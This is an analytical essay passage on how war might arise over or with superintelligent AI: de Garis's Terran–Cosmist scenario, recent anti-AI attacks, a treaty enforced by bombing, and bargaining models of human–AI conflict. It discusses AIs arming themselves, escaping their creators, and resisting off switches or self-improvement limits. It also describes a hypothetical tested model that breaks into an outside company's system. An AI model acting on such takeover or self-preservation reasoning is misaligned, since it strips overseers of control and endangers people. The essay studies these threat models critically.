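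In December 2000, the committee of Britain's largest AI society objected in Times Higher Education's *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* to Warwick giving the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures for children. It complained that he had often claimed that children of the time would be slaves of robots when they were in their fifties, and that AI researchers had let such opinions go unchallenged for too long.

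Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads these books as modern apocalyptic writing. According to *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a new, heavenly one and expected to enter it in purified bodies. In Kurzweil's version, people leave their bodies by copying their minds into machines. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) counts de Garis's book among the works that support this vision, and notes that he suggests the laws of physics may make the rise of such machines inevitable.

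De Garis's story resembles apocalyptic religion. He calls Cosmism a scientist's religion and artilects gods, and his story has a chosen few and a final battle. But apocalyptic believers expect God to save the faithful, while artilects may exterminate Cosmists along with everyone else.

A forecast can resemble a religious story and still be true. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* says such stories usually move from a prophecy, through a period of trials that may include war, to a climax at which humanity's survival is at stake. An accurate warning about nuclear war would fit the same outline. The resemblance is instead a reason to check for steps that a dramatic story needs but the argument does not support. In de Garis's case, that step is the war itself. He explains why people would be afraid, but says much less about why they would kill their opponents instead of closing the laboratories.

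### Politics, threats and attacks so far

According to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), de Garis expected two Hollywood films to make his subject mainstream by 2014. In a later endorsement that the writer Calum Chace published in *Endorsements for Surviving AI*, de Garis said that the debate had reached the mainstream and that a political phase would come next, which could be very violent.

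Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards. These groups resemble the beginnings of the parties Hugo de Garis predicted, but both want American companies to keep building advanced AI, and they disagree about the rules.

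There have also been threats and some violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said he was no longer a member and that it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors said he had been carrying a document that opposed AI and named people in the industry. The same month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note objecting to data centres.

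The attack on Altman's house is the closest of these to the assassinations in de Garis's sequence. The Indianapolis shooting is a weaker match, since many people oppose data centres over noise, water use and electricity bills.

Attacks by individuals can continue for years without growing into a war. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial society. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23, and some of his victims were computer scientists or owned computer shops. Newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, but no army formed to fight for his cause. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, had far more support, but the government sent thousands of soldiers and defeated them. For violence to grow as de Garis expects, large organisations would have to adopt it, and the state would have to lose control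 or take their side. The main groups campaigning against superintelligence have condemned violence.

### A ban that states enforce by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agree with the Terrans about the danger. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country or company built it. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, and nobody could own more than the equivalent of eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Governments would also ban publishing research that made AI training more efficient, since it would let people do more with fewer chips.

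Yudkowsky and Soares propose that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the signatories should first try diplomacy and warnings. If these failed, they should sabotage or bomb the data centre, even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. Yudkowsky made the same argument in *Time* in 2023, writing that governments should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban.

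They are not Terrans in de Garis's sense, however. According to the magazine Arc's review of the book, they think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, and that more intelligent descendants of today's humans might find out how to build one. De Garis's scheme has no camp for people who, like the Cosmists, want superintelligence built, but only once someone knows how to control it, although the polls suggest that this may be a common view.

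Enforcing a treaty would also differ from the Terran purge in its targets and motives. De Garis's Terrans kill people for what they believe and might do. A treaty would forbid particular equipment and activities, so a government could avoid attack by shutting down the data centre or letting inspectors in, and engineers who had worked on AI could move to other work. A Cosmist facing a purge has no such choice and therefore has a strong reason to fight. Governments acting under a published agreement also have to justify an attack to each other and to their citizens, whereas the Terrans of the 2008 paper take power in a coup. Yudkowsky has repeatedly opposed violence by individuals, which he considers both wrong and useless for stopping AI.

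The difference depends partly on technology. De Garis feared that people might one day build artilects in their basements. Police could then enforce a ban only by watching everyone who knew how, and he thought democracies would become more like police states. The most advanced AI now needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a city, so governments can control the equipment without hunting its users. If better algorithms made superintelligence possible on a few ordinary computers, enforcement would depend more on watching people, as de Garis feared. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research, the part of their plan that would interfere most with scientists who had harmed nobody.

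Bombing a country that had never signed the treaty would be hard to defend in law. Treaties do not bind states that stay out of them, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. In 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Enforcers can also be wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that same year and tested a bomb in 2006, but no country attacked it.

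Whether bombing a data centre is worth the risk of nuclear war depends mainly on how likely a superintelligence is to cause human extinction. Suppose that an attack has a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, an average loss of 40 million lives. If the attack were certain to prevent the construction of a superintelligence, it would save lives on average whenever that machine had more than a 0.5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. If the attack had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing construction for good, that chance of extinction would have to exceed 5 per cent.

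Yudkowsky and Soares put the danger far above either number. Critics say that their case chains together many uncertain assumptions. The Astral Codex Ten review of their book replies that it is hard to choose probabilities for those assumptions that leave less than a 5 to 10 per cent chance of disaster in the next decade. That chance would justify, or nearly justify, the attack in the example. But the government whose data centre was about to be bombed might put the chance at one in 1,000. It would see the bombing as an unprovoked attack on its industry and might retaliate, however carefully the attackers had explained their reasons.

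The proposal is therefore safest if the United States and China both join. They could then enforce it mostly by controlling the chip supply, and a smaller country that refused would have little hope of building a superintelligence alone. If either stayed out, enforcement would mean attacking a major nuclear power, which could start the kind of war that de Garis predicted.

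## War against machines and between machines

The Terrans in Hugo de Garis's story attack early because they do not expect to beat a finished superintelligence. In the last of the five routes to war, the superintelligence already exists and fights people or other machines. Whether it would fight depends on its goals, its strength, and whether the two sides could make a deal that both would keep.

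### Why an AI might arm itself

Most predictions of such a war start from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that some means are useful for very different goals. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to make paperclips can both do more if nobody switches them off and they control more resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger (2018), in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, add military power to the list of common means. They count as military anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, so a computer virus qualifies as well as a bomb. Their argument has five main steps:

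| Step | Does it rest on convergence? | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals last indefinitely or cover the whole Earth | No | Its goals may be narrow or have a deadline |
| To achieve them, it has to survive and stop others from interfering | Yes | It may care more about obeying its operators than about finishing |
| It therefore seeks power over every rival, which takes weapons | Yes | Trade, law or allies may protect it more cheaply |
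| AIs that do not arm lose to AIs that do | Partly | Weak parties can survive under someone's protection |
| A military project is likely to build the winner | No | Companies may stay ahead, and armies may insist on obedient machines |

Turchin and Denkenberger say they mean AIs with unbounded goals. An AI whose only goal is to run a warehouse for a year, for example, would gain nothing from ruling the world after that year. They also say that an AI that doesn't aim at world domination would probably have little effect on world events. This underestimates such AIs, since AI has already changed programming without seeking world domination.

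The step from power to weapons is the weakest of those that rest on convergence. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves quote a model in which rational agents trade as long as trade brings them more than force would. Suppose an AI can get resources worth 40 by trading. A war would use up 30 and give it a 60 per cent chance of taking 100, so it expects 60 − 30 = 30 from fighting and prefers to trade. If its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, it expects 50 and prefers to fight. Convergence gives an AI a reason to consider force, but its choice depends on its chance of winning and what it could get by other means.

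In a discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that the reasoning from convergence would also apply to humans, who benefit from power but mostly do not try to seize all of it. The reply was that a sufficiently powerful group of people who acted as one and cared nothing for anyone else plausibly would. If the group is divided or cares somewhat about others, its behaviour is much harder to predict, and either could be true of AI systems.

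Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI's enemies to include governments, other research teams, other AIs and its own creators, who might switch it off. They suggest it might even prepare for aliens. They calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within one year, the second AI would arrive about eight hours after the first. They concede that most existing teams are not trying to build general AI. With ten teams, the average gap would be about a month, which could be long enough for a first AI with a fast takeoff to prevent the second.

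Turchin and Denkenberger worry most about a "young" AI that has rivals but is not yet superintelligent. It would be short of time and might choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, because these take less planning, whereas a more advanced AI might win without killing anyone. But the young AI would also need electricity, spare parts and people to maintain its computers. They say that a staged catastrophe would suit only an AI with its own energy supply and a safe location, and no AI has either today.

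The claim that unarmed AIs lose is based on competition. On this view, an AI with peaceful goals would have to behave like a conqueror until it had won. But Iceland survives without an army because it has allies and its neighbours accept its borders. An AI could survive in a similar way if governments or other AIs protected it.

The argument about military builders is the most convincing part of Turchin and Denkenberger's case, because an AI that people build to fight does not have to arrive at that goal through convergence. An AI that has to escape from its creators must fight both them and the rest of the world, whereas one whose creators want to dominate the world gets their help. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect armed forces, or people with similar ambitions, to have an advantage. In 2018 they recognized that companies led the field, but they thought a government might take over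 civilian research once its military value was clear.

A break-in by an AI would not by itself be evidence of a military drive. Suppose testers tell a model that its environment is simulated, and the model ignores signs that the environment is real and breaks into an outside company's system to finish its task. That would be reckless and could do serious harm, but it would not be a bid for power. It would be more worrying if an AI kept its access after finishing the task in order to use it against a rival.

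### Goldstein on bargaining with machines

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses James Fearon's bargaining theory to ask why humans and AI systems would fight when a deal would spare both the losses of a war. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about an opponent's choices, and are about as powerful as humanity. He excludes much weaker systems because they could not fight a war, and much stronger ones because they would have no reason to bargain.

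That middle range might not last long. Suppose it runs from a tenth of humanity's strength to ten times humanity's strength. If AI's strength doubles every year, the two sides have more than six years to bargain, but if it doubles every month, they have less than seven months.

AI systems also have no government to make war or sign a peace. Goldstein thinks they could develop one gradually, beginning with strikes against the companies that use them. They could then pool money in digital currencies to pay for a common police force. He also considers a civil war in which badly treated AI systems fight as guerrillas inside a country with a weak government. Both possibilities assume that many AIs would see themselves as one side, though some might have more in common with their owners than with a competitor's AI.

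The first obstacle to a deal is disagreement about who would win. As in a crisis between states, overconfidence can leave no division that satisfies both sides. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, no division satisfies both when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent. If it would destroy half, the estimates would have to add up to more than 200 per cent, which is impossible. In this model, if war would be destructive enough, even two very overconfident sides have a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

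However, an AI might not mind the losses that humans do. Suppose humans would lose half of what they value in a war but the AI would lose only a twentieth, and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Humans expect 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the total from war, and the AI expects 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. These add up to 1.015, which is slightly more than the total, so no peaceful split can satisfy both.

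Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AI to disagree widely about who would win a war. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and nobody knows how well weapons designed to hurt people would work against software. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may be certain that humans would win because they see AI as a tool that can never resist.

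The commitment problem is another obstacle, and it would be worse between humans and AIs than between most states because AI can improve suddenly. Goldstein thinks compromise would be especially hard over an AI's right to improve itself and humans' ability to switch it off, because any concession on either would change the balance of power.

Suppose, for example, that an AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war against humans if they had a working off switch and a 60 per cent chance if they did not, and that war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. The AI offers to accept a quarter of the resources if humans remove the switch. Once the switch is gone, the AI can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent from fighting, so humans have little reason to believe it will settle for 25. If humans keep the switch, the AI can expect only 8 per cent from fighting, and it has little reason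 to believe that they will go on giving it 25.

A war between humans and AI might also be unusually hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies restrain themselves at obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, even without an agreement. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the restrained side gets nothing. On these numbers, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

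Dividing lines help create that confidence, but they work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein probably overstates this difference, since AI systems depend on chips, power stations and cables, which have physical locations and take years to replace. He mentions an old proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard that could make use of this dependence. Each side would publish a "price list" for attacks in advance, for example one computing centre for one city.

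### What could make a deal hold

Goldstein's remedies address these causes. Better tests, war games and research into how AI systems reach their decisions would reduce disagreement about who would win. Limiting AI's growth and banning self-improvement would slow the shift in power. Property rights and contracts would let AI systems trade with people, so both would lose more from a war. He also suggests giving AI systems citizenship or their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

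Some of these measures conflict. An AI with property, allies and a territory has more to lose from war but is also better equipped to fight one. A separate state would give AI systems the government they otherwise lack. Citizenship is also a problem because software can copy itself. An AI that made 200 million copies of itself could outvote the American electorate if every copy could vote, but without votes for copies, AI citizens would not have equal rights. Better measurement is the safest of Goldstein's proposals because it would be useful even if AI never became a political actor.

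In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025), Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher at Diego Portales University in Chile, is more suspicious of attempts to control AI. Totschnig thinks earlier writers worried too much about an AI that carries out its instructions in a disastrous way, and neglected one that sees humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them. If humans and the AI could destroy each other, their mutual vulnerability could lead to all-out war. Efforts to control the AI might therefore cause the catastrophe they are supposed to prevent.

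Totschnig and Goldstein both fear a war between two sides that can hurt each other, but Goldstein would cap AI's abilities, the kind of measure that Totschnig thinks might provoke an attack. They also compare the situation to different games. Totschnig lists the prisoner's dilemma among the keywords of a 2023 version of his paper, while Goldstein uses a stag hunt to describe how a war might escalate. According to the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cooperation can be stable in a stag hunt but not in a single prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance might therefore be enough to sustain cooperation in Goldstein's game, but Totschnig's would require a change in the rewards.

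Whether control does more harm than good depends on how many peaceful AIs it would turn hostile. Suppose that 20 per cent of new AGIs would attack humans if left uncontrolled, and that controls stop three-quarters of these attacks. If controls also provoke 10 per cent of the other AGIs to attack, the total risk falls from 20 per cent to 5 + 8 = 13 per cent. If they provoke 20 per cent, it rises to 5 + 16 = 21 per cent. In this example, Totschnig is right only if controls provoke more than about 19 per cent of the otherwise peaceful AGIs. His warning is weakest for systems that do not care about their own survival, because an off switch does not threaten them.

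### War between AI systems

Two AIs could fight even if both wanted to help people. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two benevolent AIs that disagree about which would do more good. If their goals are close enough, they might merge or cooperate. But if either suspects the other of lying about its goals, each may arm itself in case the other tries to shut it down. A war between them could kill people because the AIs' computers are in cities, or because the weapons spread out of control. Each AI might even threaten to hurt people, knowing that the other cares about them.

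Turchin and Denkenberger trace the idea of rival military machines to Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959). A character in it predicts that the United States and the Soviet Union, once they can improve their weapons no further, will try to improve the minds that command them. Each will build a strategic computer whose first demand is to be made larger. Parliaments will lose control of spending because the delay caused by debate would give the enemy an advantage. In this version, the machines are rivals because the states that built them are, and neither state can safely let its machine slow down.

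*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) considers what would happen if a single AI, or "singleton", took charge of everything. A singleton could end war, because no independent government would be left to wage it. But the prospect of a singleton could also start a terrible war between a country that had one and countries close to building their own. Zweibelson, a military theorist, imagines the United States, Israel and China all nearing completion of a singleton. The first singleton might persuade the other two countries to stop and offer to protect everyone, or it might launch a nuclear attack on them before they could finish.

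The peaceful half of the paradox is true almost by definition, since one ruler cannot go to war with itself. But that does not rule out rebellion or guarantee that people would live well. Zweibelson suggests that they might live in a kind of zoo whose bars they could not see. Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, is more hopeful and expects an AGI to set up a world government for good reasons, namely to stabilise the world and consolidate its own position. Turchin and Denkenberger give the second of these as a motive for conquest, so observers could disagree about whether the same behaviour was good government or an attack.

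A government about to lose its independence would have the usual reasons for a preventive attack, and so would a singleton that feared a rival. The violent half of Zweibelson's scenario therefore does not depend on the machine being mysterious. Zweibelson also claims that a superintelligence would think in ways no human could understand. If so, nobody can be confident that it would strike first or want to rule.

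In 2023 Zweibelson thought superintelligence was decades or even centuries away. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), he expects AI that exceeds human ability within a decade, and he imagines two rival AIs instead of a single ruler. In his scenario, America's AGI persuades the country's leaders that only it can protect them from China's, and it takes over their defence systems in May 2030. Within 12 hours China's AGI decides that an attack is almost certain and responds. Each AGI obeys a rule against harming people, so they destroy each other's systems instead, along with nearly all advanced technology. People are left living as they did in the seventeenth century and cannot tell which side won.

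The rule against harming people would protect very few of them. The world had well under a billion people in the seventeenth century and now has more than eight billion, who depend on electricity, fertilizer and transport for food. The scenario also weakens Zweibelson's advice that the "Free World" should win the race to AGI. In his story, America has a strong AGI and triggers the attack by deciding to put it in charge of the country's defences. Leaders who kept the decision for themselves would have more time to find out whether China was really about to strike.

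### Whether a peace treaty would bind the machines

*Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) proposed an agreement to prevent wars that a state wages using a superintelligence and wars that a superintelligence wages for itself. John Draper and Elias Carayannis published a fuller version in 2022. States would promise not to declare or fight wars against each other and would take their complaints to the United Nations. An optional protocol would commit them to ending civil wars through negotiation, and a separate convention would ban superintelligence weapons. The treaty would take effect once 40 countries had ratified it.

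Carayannis and Draper expect governments to comply with the agreement partly out of self-interest and partly because they want other countries' respect. They base this on research into why Britain and the United States accepted the 1949 Geneva Conventions. They also hope that a superintelligence would treat the agreement as evidence of what humanity wants and refuse an order to conquer the world.

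The treaty would be weakest against the actors its proponents fear most. Forty countries could ratify it without a nuclear power among them, just as no nuclear power had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons when it took effect in 2021. A state that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would have little reason to fear the United Nations, especially if it had a Security Council veto. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and later invaded other countries. The treaty would measure progress by deaths in armed conflict, which could keep falling while a government secretly prepared an attack.

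Draper admits that the plan "cannot cope with non-state actors", which would include a company or criminal group that built the machine. A superintelligence would not be a party to the treaty either. It would respect the agreement only if it already cared what humans wanted, and then its goals would protect people more than the treaty would. The plan is more promising as a way to reduce hostility between governments before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, less enmity always lowers the risk of disaster.

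### Machine-made commitments

Treaties are weak because governments can break them, and AI might change that. If a machine could carry out a promise that its owner could not cancel, a rising state could reassure a declining one. In the earlier example of two states dividing an income over ten years, the declining state expected 30 from fighting immediately. A reliable machine that paid out equal shares every year would give it 50.

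If the machine failed after the first year, the declining state would have received 5 and could expect almost nothing afterwards. Even with that risk, waiting is better than fighting if the state is more than about 56 per cent sure that the machine will work. With nuclear weapons involved, a government would probably demand much greater certainty.

In 2014, Patrick LaVictoire and his colleagues described how two computer programs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each could read the other's code before choosing. Each program follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate". Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that both will find the proof and cooperate. Neither will cooperate with a program that always cheats. Two AIs might also simulate a war and divide the disputed resources according to the result. That would remove disagreement about who would win,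 provided that neither concealed a weapon from the simulation.

These methods work only if an AI runs the code it shows, and Turchin and Denkenberger point out that it could show a rival fake code. Modern AI is also much harder to read than the programs in LaVictoire's proof. It consists of billions of numbers that engineers cannot translate into a list of intentions, so a rival could inspect a genuine copy and still not know what it would do in a crisis. The owner might also retrain or unplug the machine the next day.

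The promise binds a government only if the government cannot override the machine, but this gives the machine part of the government's power. If the promise concerns weapons and the machine mistakenly detects a violation, nobody can stop it from retaliating.

Binding commitments can also serve as threats. Rendall and colleagues think AGI might make such commitments possible, and they expect new opportunities for coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation. A state could program an AI to attack unless its rival gave up a disputed island, then prove that nobody could cancel the order. If the rival had already made the opposite commitment, neither could back down. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw away their steering wheels.

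AI could therefore remove one cause of war while giving states a reason to make threats before their rivals do. Machine-made commitments look safest when they are narrow, involve no weapons and can be checked by outsiders. For example, a data centre's chips could stop working if its owner exceeded an agreed limit on computing power.
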